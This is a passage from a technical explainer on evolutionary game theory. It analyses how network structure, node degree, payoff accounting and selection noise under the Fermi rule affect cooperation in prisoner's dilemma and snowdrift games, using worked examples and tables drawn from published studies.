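Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) extend the equation to group games with any number of strategies in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*. They find that, under the Fermi rule with weak selection, a strategy spreads if its players earn more on average than their neighbours. This makes cooperation hard to sustain, because a cooperator's contributions go to the same neighbours it competes with.

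### Why defectors win at high noise

In every prisoner's dilemma, T is above R and P is above S, so R + S is less than T + P and H is negative. The network then lowers S and raises T, which makes defection more attractive in the modified game. In the donation game, the two players on a border link receive the same number of benefits on average, but the cooperator also pays the cost in all z of its games. Its average payoff is therefore lower by z times the cost, whatever the share of cooperators.

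In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives

U_C − U_D = −(b − 1)[(z − 2)ρ + 1].

The sign changes at b = 1 for every value of ρ, so the two limits of coexistence coincide there, which is consistent with the simulated upper threshold at very high noise.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation is a poor approximation for the weak prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule when selection is stronger, although they expected it to remain a good one. It excludes coexistence at any b, while simulations at moderate noise find coexistence on both sides of b = 1. The equation leaves out the effect of payoffs on the local arrangement of cooperators and defectors. If K is large but finite, a cooperator with few cooperating neighbours is slightly more likely to switch than one with many. The cooperators that switch therefore break fewer links between cooperators than average cooperators would, so clusters become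 slightly denser. For z = 4, including this effect in the pair approximation moves the upper threshold from 1 to about 1 + 1/(3K), which is 1.17 at K = 2 and matches the value from the full equations.

### The snowdrift mixture on a network

Cooperators and defectors already coexist in a well-mixed snowdrift game, so weak selection can move the mixture without destroying it. With a cost c for clearing the road alone, H = (1 − 1.5c)/(z − 2), and the equilibrium share of cooperators becomes

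ρ* = (1 − c + H)/(1 − c/2).

If this exceeds 1, everyone ends up cooperating, and if it is below zero, cooperators die out.

| Cost c | Well mixed | Eight neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.824 | 0.931 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.076 | 0 |

The network increases the share of whichever strategy is already more common in the well-mixed equilibrium. With four neighbours, H is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and the share of cooperators rises from 0.667 to 0.833. At c = 0.8, H is −0.1 and the share falls from 0.333 to 0.167. The effect changes direction at c = 2/3, regardless of the number of neighbours. With R = 1 and P = 0, H is positive when S is greater than T − 1, which is the weak-selection condition that Roca and colleagues quote.

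With four neighbours, both strategies persist only when c is between 0.4 and about 0.857. A network can therefore prevent coexistence that the payoffs alone would support, leaving only cooperators or only defectors.

Ohtsuki and Nowak note that their result agrees in direction with Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, in which space reduced cooperation when the cost was high, but that the numbers are hard to compare because those simulations did not use weak selection. The point at which cooperators die out gives a rough check. With eight neighbours, it is c = 14/15, or 0.933, according to the formula, while Fu and colleagues found 0.875 under much stronger selection.

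Villegas and Meloni's results on a triangular grid provide another check of the formula. With six neighbours, R = 1, P = 0 and T = 1.1, the formula predicts that cooperators survive if S is above 0.02. The measured threshold at K = 1 was 0.0375. The threshold in a well-mixed population is zero, so the formula predicts the correct direction of the shift and about half its size. It cannot be exact here, because K = 1 is not weak selection and the pair approximation ignores the grid's many triangles.

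### Fixation on any network

The pair approximation assumes an infinite population and, in its standard form, a regular graph without triangles. Under weak selection, coalescent theory is exact for a finite population of N players on any network, but it does not give the mixed state. Such a population eventually reaches all-cooperation or all-defection, and the theory gives whether payoffs raise or lower the probability of all-cooperation.

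Under blind copying, where payoffs have no effect, the strategy of a single cooperator placed at random among defectors takes over a population of N with probability 1/N on any network. Researchers say that selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise this fixation probability above 1/N. In a population of 1,000, a fixation probability of 0.0011 would meet this standard, although cooperation would still disappear in 99.89 per cent of runs. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) used the same standard with the pair approximation. For two other update rules, its conditions match those of the replicator equation on graphs.

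*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews these methods. Coalescent theory traces strategies back in time. Under blind copying, each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. This chain of sources is a random walk on the network. The chains of two players eventually meet at a common source, and the time until they do is the pair's coalescence time. Players whose chains meet quickly are likely to have the same strategy.

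The calculation has three steps:

1. Write down the condition for cooperation to succeed. For the Fermi rule, take every link between a cooperator and a defector and add up the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's. The average of this sum over all histories of blind copying must be positive.
2. Insert the payoffs of the game. The condition then contains only coalescence times.
3. Solve a system of linear equations to find these times for the network in question.

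On a regular graph, the sum in the first step is the exact sum over links with each tanh replaced by the payoff difference inside it. This replacement is accurate when K is very large.

Every pair of players has its own coalescence time, so for N players the equations involve an N² × N² matrix. For 1,000 players, the matrix has a million rows, which the review says is too large for a laptop's memory. The largest population the review reports from the literature had about 5,000 players. A laptop can easily simulate a 400 × 400 grid, which has 160,000 players.

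### Why fixation does not describe a mixture

A fixation probability doesn't measure how many players cooperate before fixation, or for how long. Wang and colleagues note that it equals the final share of cooperators averaged over many runs. An average of one half would therefore mean that half the runs ended in all-cooperation and half in all-defection, whereas in a mixed state cooperators and defectors coexist within a single run.

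The weak-selection condition also excludes the mixed states found in simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma. The review illustrates this with a 100 × 100 grid where b is 1.7 and neighbours compete to fill a vacant place, which is a different update rule from the Fermi rule. At K = 100, the population behaves almost as if players copied each other blindly, and it soon ends up with a single strategy. At K = 10, the share of cooperators fluctuates around a steady level.

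The replicator equation on graphs can describe a lasting mixture in the snowdrift game, even under weak selection, because it assumes an infinite population, where random drift disappears. Coalescent theory assumes a finite population and payoff effects so small that drift dominates. Both calculations are correct within their limits, but neither applies to a finite population at K = 0.4, where payoffs strongly affect who copies whom.

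At that strength, an exact calculation has to cover every possible arrangement, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the population. According to the review, this is feasible only for special networks such as the star, in which one central player is linked to all the others. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki add that no simple general formula exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which is still an open question in computer science.

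## How does a node's degree change its payoff and its influence?

The calculations so far give every player the same number of neighbours, but in most real networks of contacts a few people have far more links than the rest. The usual model is a scale-free network, in which the number of nodes falls with degree according to a power law. Most simulations build one with a method by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, which adds nodes one at a time and links each to a few existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their degree. If each new node brings two links, the average degree is 4, as on the square grid. Half the players then have only two neighbours, while one in 70 is a hub with 20 or more. Together, these hubs hold one seventh of all link ends.

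### Two effects on a single link

Take a link between a cooperator i, with k_i neighbours and payoff U_i, and a defector j, with k_j neighbours and payoff U_j. If j looks at i, it copies i with probability

W = 1/(1 + exp[(U_j − U_i)/K]).

If i looks at j, it copies j with probability 1 − W. On a regular graph, both have the same chance, 1/z, of looking at each other when they revise. With unequal degrees, j looks at i with probability 1/k_j and i looks at j with probability 1/k_i, so the sum over links for the expected change in the number of cooperators in one update becomes

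(1/N) × Σ [W/k_j − (1 − W)/k_i].

A player with more neighbours plays more games, which changes its payoff U and therefore the imitation probability W. It also has more neighbours who may compare their payoffs with its own, and it is less likely to choose any particular neighbour for comparison.

Every player revises its strategy once per unit of time on average, whatever its degree, but neighbours look at some players much more often than others. If a hub has 20 neighbours with four links each, each neighbour looks at the hub in a quarter of its revisions, so the hub serves as a model five times per unit of time, compared with once for a player with four such neighbours.

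Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, track the same balance for each player, using the player's degree and its number of neighbours with the other strategy. They find that networks where all nodes have the same degree favour coexistence, while scale-free networks favour one strategy taking over.

### Counting cooperators by their links

If payoffs have no effect, W is always one half, and each link between a cooperator i and a defector j contributes (1/2N)(1/k_j − 1/k_i) to the expected change in the number of cooperators. This is positive if the cooperator has more neighbours than the defector, so the number of cooperators tends to rise when they occupy the hubs.

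This drift disappears if each cooperator counts in proportion to its degree. The degree-weighted density ω is the sum of the cooperators' degrees divided by the sum of all degrees, or the share of link ends that belong to cooperators. When the defector j switches, cooperators gain k_j link ends, which cancels the factor 1/k_j. When the cooperator i switches, they lose k_i, which cancels 1/k_i. With k̄ for the average degree, the expected rate of change is

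dω/dt = (1/Nk̄) × Σ tanh[(U_i − U_j)/2K].

This formula is exact on any network. It is the formula for regular graphs with ω in place of ρ and k̄ in place of z. If payoffs have no effect, every term is zero, so ω stays constant on average. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* proves that ω stays constant on average under blind copying.

Without mutation, ω eventually reaches 0 or 1. Blind copying does not change the average of ω, so the probability that cooperation takes over equals the initial value of ω. A single cooperator with k neighbours therefore takes over with probability k/(Nk̄), which averages to 1/N over all positions. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) finds that a cooperator with more neighbours is also more likely to take over under weak selection.

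In a star with 20 outer players, a lone cooperator at the centre is one of 21 players but has 20 of the 40 link ends. If players copy a random neighbour, cooperation therefore takes over with probability one half. If they instead impose their strategy on a random neighbour, the probability is 1 in 401, because the outer players keep overwriting the centre, while the centre overwrites only one of them at a time. On a regular graph, the result would not depend on who copies whom.

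*Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* also shows that under blind copying, the share of cooperators among players of each degree approaches ω within a few units of time, provided the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated. If only the hubs with 20 or more neighbours cooperate at the start, the overall share of cooperators soon rises from 1.4 to about 14 per cent on average, and the share among those hubs falls to the same level. Any lasting difference in cooperation between hubs and other players must therefore come from payoffs.

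### A hub beside a defector with two links

When b = 1.5, a cooperator hub with 20 neighbours, ten of them cooperators, earns 10. A defecting neighbour with only two links, both to cooperators, earns 3. The defector averages 1.5 per game and the hub only 0.5, but the hub earns more in total because it plays ten times as many games.

| | Accumulated payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Hub earns | 10 | 0.5 |
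| Defector earns | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defector copies the hub, if it looks at it | almost certain | 0.076 |
| Hub copies the defector, if it looks at it | 0.000000025 | 0.924 |
| Rate at which the defector switches through this link | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| Rate at which the hub switches through this link | 0.000000001 | 0.046 |

The last two rows are rates per unit of time, and they include the chance that one player picks the other for comparison, which is 1/2 for the defector and 1/20 for the hub. With accumulated payoffs, the defector will probably switch to cooperation within a few units of time, while the hub practically never changes strategy.

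With averaged payoffs, the comparison reverses, and the hub now loses about 12 times out of 13. Yet the hub copies the defector at nearly the same rate as the defector copies the hub, because the defector picks the hub for comparison ten times as often as the hub picks the defector. Averaging removes the effect of degree on payoff but not its effect on how often a node is picked. Cooperators still fare badly at equal rates, since they lose 20 link ends when the hub switches and gain only two when the defector does. If all ten defecting neighbours are like this one, the hub switches at a rate of 0.46 per unit of time.

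Averaging also shrinks all payoffs, which has the same effect as more noise when K is fixed. To keep the scales similar, Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, multiply averaged payoffs by the network's average degree. If the average degree in the example is 4, the hub's payoff becomes 2 and the defector's 6, so the hub copies the defector almost every time it compares their payoffs.

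Frozen hubs also slow down simulations. In *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) used the Fermi rule at K = 0.3 on scale-free networks of 10,000 players. When players updated in random order, the population took about 60,000 time units to settle under accumulated payoffs and 7,000 under averaged payoffs. The researchers attribute the delay to hubs whose payoffs are very large even when the population is far from its final state.

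### Why a defector hub undermines itself

At first, a hub's large payoff helps whichever strategy the hub holds. Suppose a cooperator hub and a defector hub are neighbours, and each has 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate. At b = 1.5, the cooperator earns 10 and the defector earns 15. The hubs' other neighbours have few links and low payoffs, so they copy the hub next to them.

As on a regular graph, a neighbour that switches to cooperation by copying a hub raises that hub's payoff by 1, and one that switches to defection by copying a hub lowers that hub's payoff by b, here 1.5. After two neighbours of each hub have switched, both hubs earn 12. Once all the small neighbours have copied their hub, the cooperator hub earns 19 and the defector hub earns only the 1.5 it gets from the cooperator hub.

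The order of events favours the cooperator hub. A neighbour with two links compares its payoff with its hub's in half of its revisions, so the two hubs' payoffs become equal after about half a unit of time. Each hub compares its payoff with the other hub's only once in 20 revisions. This usually happens long after the defector hub has lost its advantage, and the defector hub then copies the cooperator hub almost with certainty.

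Its 19 small neighbours still defect, however. The converted hub earns only 1, from the other hub, while each small neighbour earns 1.5 from the converted hub if its second neighbour also defects. With these payoffs and K = 0.4, the hub copies a small neighbour it looks at with probability 0.78, and a small neighbour that looks at the hub copies it with probability 0.22. But the 19 neighbours together look at the hub nearly ten times per unit of time, while the hub revises once. In about three cases out of four, a neighbour switches to cooperation before the hub returns to defection, and from then on the hub earns more than they do. Overall, the hub wins over its neighbours about 70 per cent of the time, despite starting out poorer, because so many of them look at it.

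Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, show a run at b = 1.5 in which the last defector hub keeps defecting for about 16,000 time units. After it switches to cooperation, its neighbours follow and the share of cooperators rises sharply.

A defector hub's payoff falls before all its neighbours copy it only if they copy it one after another. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci consider a defector at the best-connected node, surrounded by cooperators, when players always copy their best-earning neighbour. If everyone updates at once, all the hub's neighbours defect in the same step, and defection can spread through the network. If players update in random order, the first few neighbours to defect lower the hub's payoff, so the others are less likely to copy it.

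Cooperation that depends on hubs is vulnerable when hubs defect. Tomassini and colleagues let a population settle and then switched one to five cooperator hubs to defection. About one prisoner's dilemma run in six failed to recover when payoffs were accumulated and players used proportional imitation, copying only neighbours with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Switching a few randomly chosen players instead had no effect. With averaged payoffs, neither change made a noticeable difference.

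Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, reach the same conclusion about hubs under the Fermi rule. They derive how many cooperating neighbours a cooperator hub needs to earn more than a defecting neighbour. The hub needs fewer when that neighbour has few links than when it is another hub, so cooperation spreads first to neighbours with few links. Their cooperation then raises the hub's payoff until it can convert another hub to cooperation.

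### From accumulated to averaged payoffs

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku studied what happens between the two ways of counting. They gave a player with accumulated payoff P and degree k the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so that α = 1 means accumulated and α = 0 means averaged payoffs. Their networks had 5,000 to 50,000 players and an average degree of 4. They used proportional imitation, not the Fermi rule.

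With accumulated payoffs, cooperators dominated at every b between 1 and 2. Their share declined steadily at every b as α fell and payoffs shifted from accumulated to averaged. With averaged payoffs, cooperators nearly died out above b = 1.2, much as they do on regular graphs under the same rule. Tomassini and colleagues interpolated between the two payoff schemes with a different formula and also found a steady decline.

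Szolnoki and colleagues divided the players into three classes by degree and followed each one at b = 1.5. As α decreased, cooperation declined first among players with few links, then in the middle class, and much later among the hubs. They also divided ω, the share of link ends that belong to cooperators, by the share of players who cooperate. This ratio rose above 1 as cooperation declined, and returned to 1 only when defectors had taken over almost the whole network.

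A small α is enough to help hubs because the formula multiplies the averaged payoff by 1 + α(k − 1), which grows with the number of neighbours k. At α = 0.05, this factor is 1.05 for a player with two neighbours and 5.95 for one with 100. In the earlier example, the hub with 20 neighbours overtakes the defector with two links once α exceeds 0.125.

The direction of copying changes even more suddenly. With accumulated payoffs, players of middle and high degree almost never switched, and strategies spread from them to players with fewer links. This remained the main direction at every α above zero that the researchers examined. It reversed only at α = 0, where payoffs are fully averaged. Players with few links then became the ones others copied. This makes sense because an average over two games takes extreme values more easily than an average over 100. A defector whose only neighbour is a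 cooperator hub earns b, the highest possible average payoff, while the hub can average at most 1.

In the simulations, averaging hurts cooperators without driving them out of the hubs. Close to α = 0, cooperators still occupy the hubs most of the time, but the hubs switch strategy so often that cooperation has no time to spread from them.

Tomassini and colleagues argue that accumulated payoffs reflect differences in how many partners people have, while averaged payoffs suit cases in which a well-connected person meets each partner less often or has to spend resources on each relationship. Maciejewski and colleagues find that unequal degrees support more cooperation than equal ones when players interact rarely, but that the difference nearly vanishes when they interact often.

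Yoshino and Masuda tested averaged payoffs under the Fermi rule with 100 players who could also make and break links. Links between two cooperators lasted longest. Cooperation survived under both payoffs if links changed fast enough and enough players cooperated at the start. They note that averaged payoffs do not bring this benefit on fixed networks.

### Why adding a constant changes the outcome

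Add a constant a to all four payoffs of the game. No player's best reply changes, and neither does any Nash equilibrium. A player with k neighbours plays k games, so its accumulated payoff rises by ak. The payoff difference between x and y changes from U_x − U_y to

U_x − U_y + a(k_x − k_y).

When a constant a is added to every entry of the payoff matrix and players sum their payoffs over all neighbours, a player with k neighbours gains ka. The Fermi rule depends only on the payoff difference between two players, so the constant has no effect if their degrees are equal. If their degrees differ, a positive constant helps the player with more neighbours and a negative one hurts it, whatever their strategies. If players average their payoffs instead, each gains exactly a, which cancels on any network.

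A negative constant can represent the payoff a node loses by maintaining a link. The table repeats the example of the hub and the defector with two links, at b = 1.5 and K = 0.4, but subtracts a fixed amount from each node's payoff for every game it plays.

| Cost per game | Hub earns | Defector earns | Defector copies the hub, if it looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.982 |
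| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 1 | −10 | 1 | below 0.001 |

The advantage changes sides when the cost is about 0.39.

Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, simulated such a cost, h, with 5,000 players and an average degree of 8. He compared scale-free networks with random regular graphs, on which h made no difference. Like Szolnoki and colleagues, he used proportional imitation instead of the Fermi rule. He found three ranges of h on scale-free networks:

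- Below about 0.24, payoffs rose with degree, hubs rarely switched, and there was more cooperation than on the regular graph.
- Between 0.24 and 2, payoffs fell with degree, and players with few links became the models. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators if b was below 1.4. At h = 0.6, this was true only below 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone.
- Above 2, players with few links lost least and kept their initial strategies, in some cases for more than 300,000 rounds. About half the population still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the temptation, because half had cooperated at the start.

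The high cooperation in the last range is therefore a sign that the simulation had not finished. Masuda expects the three ranges to persist under other update rules, and to blur but not disappear under strong noise. This is plausible for the Fermi rule because the extra term a(k_x − k_y) does not depend on how players respond to payoff differences.

Adding a large constant to every payoff can help either cooperators or defectors. Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 from every payoff lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while adding 5 made it unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. A defector hub with 20 defecting neighbours normally earns nothing. With the added 5 it earns 100, far more than any neighbour with two links can earn, so its neighbours keep copying it. The larger the constant, the less influence a defector hub loses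 by turning its neighbours into defectors, and the more the outcome depends on which strategy happens to hold the hubs early on.

In *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) found similar effects in the snowdrift game. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks had less cooperation than square grids. When they added 1, scale-free networks had no more cooperation than random graphs, and results varied widely from run to run. They propose subtracting from each game the payoff that a player can guarantee itself, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma and S in the snowdrift game. Any added constant then cancels, but a hub still benefits from playing many games. In their prisoner's dilemma simulations, scale-free networks still supported much cooperation under this rule, though less than with plain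 accumulated payoffs.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the payoff P for mutual defection is already zero, so the correction doesn't change the payoffs. The well-known results for hubs therefore hold if a link between two defectors gives them the same payoff as having no link. If keeping the link lowers their payoff, Masuda's results are more applicable.

Cooperating can reduce a hub's payoff too. Pacheco and colleagues use a public goods game with two players per pot. Each cooperator pays in 1, and the pot is multiplied by a factor F and split equally. At F = 1.25, a cooperator gives its neighbour 0.625 and loses 0.375 itself in every game. A cooperator hub with ten cooperators among its 20 neighbours then earns 6.25 − 7.5 = −1.25.

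In another version of the game, each cooperator has a total of 1 to contribute and spreads it evenly over its games. If the hub's cooperating neighbours have two links each, the hub now earns 2.75. A defector linked to the hub receives only 0.03 from it, so it now gains little by exploiting the hub. In simulations with the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 and F = 1.8, cooperators on scale-free networks could hardly survive above an average degree of 10 when they made a separate contribution to each game. When they spread one contribution over all their games, they survived at average degrees about four times as high.

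## Do unequal degrees lead to coexistence or to the victory of one strategy?

In most simulations with the Fermi rule and accumulated payoffs, one strategy takes over on strongly unequal networks. Unequal degrees might still support coexistence in some cases, because a hub's large payoff protects whichever strategy it holds. Hubs could keep cooperating while players with few links defect, with neither group able to displace the other. This can't be the general cause of coexistence, because cooperators and defectors also coexist on the square grid and on random regular graphs, where all degrees are equal.

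### Measuring which way a population is heading

On a network, the share of cooperators alone doesn't determine whether cooperation will rise or fall, because their arrangement matters too. Pinheiro and colleagues dealt with this by averaging. Their average gradient of selection is the mean tendency of the number of cooperators to rise or fall at a given level of cooperation. They measured it in four steps:

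1. Simulate the Fermi rule with accumulated payoffs, starting from a random arrangement.
2. At every update, calculate each player's probability of switching if the update draws that player. To do this, add up the Fermi probabilities of copying each neighbour with the other strategy, and divide by the player's degree.
3. Add up these probabilities over all defectors, subtract the total for all cooperators, and divide by the population size N. The result is the expected change in the number of cooperators, the same quantity as the sum over links.
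4. Average the result over all moments, in all simulations, when the population has exactly j cooperators.

Each simulated population had 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. For each type of network, 20 million simulations covered 1,000 random networks and every possible starting number of cooperators. Each simulation lasted 100,000 updates, or 100 time units.

A root is a level of cooperation at which the gradient is zero. If the gradient is positive just below the root and negative just above it, the root is stable, and a population that strays from it tends to return. If the signs are reversed, the root is an unstable threshold, and populations on either side move away from it.

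The players are in a donation game in which the benefit exceeds the cost by 1, so two cooperators earn 1 each and the cost is the only free parameter. In a well-mixed population, the gradient of selection for this game is negative at every level of cooperation.

### Equal degrees produce a stable mixture

On random regular graphs of degree 4, the gradient has a stable root between all-defection and all-cooperation, which moves toward all-defection as the cost rises. The simulated populations spent most of their time near this root. There is also an unstable root close to zero, because a cooperator without cooperating neighbours does badly, but this second root has little influence on the outcome.

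The mixture takes time to appear. With a cost of 0.01 and β = 10, the gradient is at first negative everywhere, because randomly placed cooperators have not yet formed clusters. Once clusters form, the gradient becomes positive over part of the range, and the population settles at the new stable root. The gradient therefore depends on both the number of cooperators and how long the population has been evolving. It is an average over many runs, so single runs can differ from it.

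Every pair of neighbours still plays a prisoner's dilemma, but the population as a whole evolves much as it would in a snowdrift game. It differs in that the gradient has two roots. In a well-mixed population playing a two-player game, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is linear in ρ, so it can cross zero only once. Pinheiro and colleagues compare the two-root case to games among larger groups that need a minimum number of cooperators to succeed.

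A cost of 0.01 makes the dilemma very mild. On the square grid at the same noise, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators die out at a cost of about 0.021 on this scale, so the stable mixture occurs only in a narrow range of games.

### Scale-free networks produce a threshold

On Barabási–Albert networks, the unstable root is much higher and largely determines the outcome, while the stable root moves to the edge of full cooperation. A population above the unstable root therefore tends towards all-cooperation, and a population below it tends towards all-defection. Higher costs raise this threshold.

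The threshold also changes during a run. Pinheiro and colleagues followed two populations that both started with half the players cooperating, at a cost of 0.25. In both, the threshold started high and fell over time. One population kept enough cooperators until the threshold fell below its fraction of cooperators, and it then reached full cooperation. In the other, cooperation fell too fast for this to happen, and defectors took over.

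Coexistence on a regular graph depends on each strategy gaining when it is rare, and hubs weaken this advantage for both strategies. In the weak prisoner's dilemma at b = 1.5 and K = 0.4, a lone defector among cooperators on a graph of degree 4 earns 6, and its neighbours earn 3. On a Barabási–Albert network with the same average degree, half the players have only two links, and a lone defector with two links earns 3. A cooperating neighbour with k links earns k − 1, which is more than 3 if it has at least five links. Half of all link ends belong to players with five or more links, so typically one of the defector's two neighbours earns more than it does. Defection can spread among players with few links, but it has trouble spreading through hubs.

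Suppose a single cooperator sits on a hub with 20 neighbours, each with two links. It earns nothing, while its neighbours earn 1.5 each. When the hub revises its strategy, it copies a neighbour with probability 0.98. A neighbour that compares itself with the hub copies it with probability 0.02, and the neighbours together make this comparison ten times per unit of time. A neighbour therefore starts cooperating before the hub defects only about one time in five. If five neighbours already cooperate, the hub earns 5, and the odds favour cooperation. Cooperators thus tend to fail below a threshold frequency and succeed above it.

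### Were the two networks under the same selection?

The figures for equal degrees use β = 1 and β = 10 (K = 1 and K = 0.1), with a cost of 0.01. The scale-free runs that Pinheiro and colleagues followed over time use β = 0.1 (K = 10), with a cost of 0.25. The comparison over time therefore changes the degree distribution, β and the cost at once.

The next table gives the probability of copying a neighbour who earns more, for a small lead and for a lead of the size a hub can have.

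| Neighbour's lead | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.881 |

At β = 0.1, players with few links copy one another almost regardless of payoff, but they still tend to copy hubs. The same β therefore produces weak selection on a graph of degree 4 and fairly strong selection around a hub.

The high-noise formula roughly indicates what would happen with equal degrees under the scale-free settings. With four neighbours and a cost of 0.25, a cooperator on a border link earns on average 1 less than the defector it faces. At β = 0.1, cooperators would fall from half the population to one per cent in about 140 time units. Equal degrees would therefore produce no lasting mixture for hubs to destroy, and at these settings hubs give cooperators a chance of taking over where they would otherwise die out.

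The comparison still lacks a scale-free network under strong selection. *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (2012), by the same three researchers, reports that equal-degree networks are very sensitive to selection strength (β), while the threshold dynamics of strongly unequal networks are robust to it. β is therefore unlikely to explain the threshold, but it explains why the mixture on equal-degree networks appears in some settings and not in others. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) ran the Fermi rule on model social networks, where degrees also differ, with β from 10 down to 0.01. Average cooperation fell as β fell, and network structure stopped affecting it once copying was almost random. The results were similar to earlier ones on Barabási–Albert networks, with slightly less cooperation.

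### Intermediate inequality

*Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) varies the inequality of degrees gradually while keeping the same game, the Fermi rule, 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. The networks grow one node at a time, and a parameter α sets how strongly new nodes prefer to link to older ones. In a very large network, the number of nodes with degree k falls as k to the power −(1 + α)/α.

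At β = 0.3, the range of costs at which cooperators always won was widest for α between 0.6 and 0.9, which corresponds to powers between about −2.7 and −2.1. The "intermediate" networks in the title are therefore more unequal than the standard scale-free model, the Barabási–Albert network, which has a power of −3. As α rose past 0.9, the range of costs at which cooperators could win kept growing, but the range at which they always won shrank.

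Pinheiro and Hartmann report each result as a level of cooperation, the average share of cooperators over 10,000 runs. A level of one half means that about half the runs ended with all cooperators and half with all defectors, not that the two coexisted. The gradient supports this reading because, at β = 0.3 and a cost of 0.25, a single unstable root dominated it across the whole range of α, and populations tend to move away from an unstable root toward all cooperators or all defectors.

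The starting strategies of players with low or medium degree predicted little about the final outcome. Those of the hubs, the players with more than two thirds of the highest degree in the network, predicted it strongly wherever the result was in doubt. This explains the cooperation levels near one half, because hubs, like all players, start as cooperators or defectors with equal probability. Even when the hubs started as cooperators, cooperation rarely survived if few other players cooperated at the start.

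They conclude that cooperation needs a minimum of inequality. This conclusion depends on the games they tested. The main comparison used costs of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, all far above the costs at which cooperators survive on a regular graph. Their series also contains no network in which all players have the same degree. Even at α = 0, where newcomers choose at random, about a third of the players have two links and others have many more.

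### Frozen cooperators and players who keep switching

Other simulations do produce lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors on scale-free networks. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) studied the weak prisoner's dilemma among 4,000 players with an average degree of 4 in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*. All players update at once by proportional imitation, using accumulated payoffs. Each player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earns more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by b times the larger of the two degrees. Players never copy a neighbour who earns less, so there are no mistakes.

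The researchers let each population settle for at least 5,000 rounds and then watched every player for another 10,000. Some players cooperated throughout, some defected throughout, and the rest kept switching. Over a wide range of b, the switching players were the largest group. The share of cooperators stayed steady because switches to cooperation and switches to defection balanced.

On Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed one connected cluster, which contained the hubs. On random graphs without large hubs, they formed several clusters over a wide range of b, and more of their members were linked to players who kept switching strategies. As b rose, the cluster on the Barabási–Albert network gradually lost its outer members, while cooperation on the random graph collapsed more abruptly. Permanent cooperators were never linked directly to permanent defectors, because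 one would eventually copy the other, so switching players always separated the two groups.

A small example shows how such a mixture can last forever. Let b = 1.5, and take a hub with 30 steadily cooperating neighbours and a defector D. Two other players link only to the hub and to D.

1. When one of these two players defects, it earns 1.5 from the hub. The hub earns at least 30, so the player sooner or later copies the hub.
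2. As a cooperator, the player earns 1 from the hub and nothing from D. D now earns at least 1.5, so the player sooner or later copies D.
3. The hub never copies the two players, because they earn less than it does. D never copies them either, because whenever one of them cooperates, D earns more.

The hub always cooperates, D always defects, and the two players between them keep switching strategies forever. The hub's high degree is essential because it keeps the hub's payoff above the most a low-degree defector can earn.

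### What the Fermi rule does to frozen players

Under the Fermi rule, a player always has some chance of switching while it has a neighbour with the other strategy. The next table compares two cooperators, a hub with 30 cooperating neighbours and a player at the edge of the cluster who has four. It gives the probability that each copies a defector who earns 3, given that it has chosen that defector for comparison.

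| | No mistakes | K = 0.1 | K = 0.4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, earns 30 | 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.063 |
| Edge member, earns 4 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.475 |

At K = 0.4, the edge of the cluster becomes unstable, but the hub keeps cooperating. At K = 10, the noise level Pinheiro and colleagues used in their scale-free runs, even the hub copies such a defector in about one of every 16 comparisons.

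In the small example, the mixture breaks down through D. If only one of D's neighbours cooperates, D's payoff is only 0.5 higher than that neighbour's, and D copies it with probability 0.22 at K = 0.4. D switches this way about once every 16 time units. In about half of these cases, the remaining defector copies the hub before D switches back, and all four players then cooperate. At K = 0.1, D switches only about once every 600 time units. The mixture would be permanent if players never made the mistake of copying a neighbour with a lower payoff. With such mistakes it is temporary, and here the hub's strategy wins.

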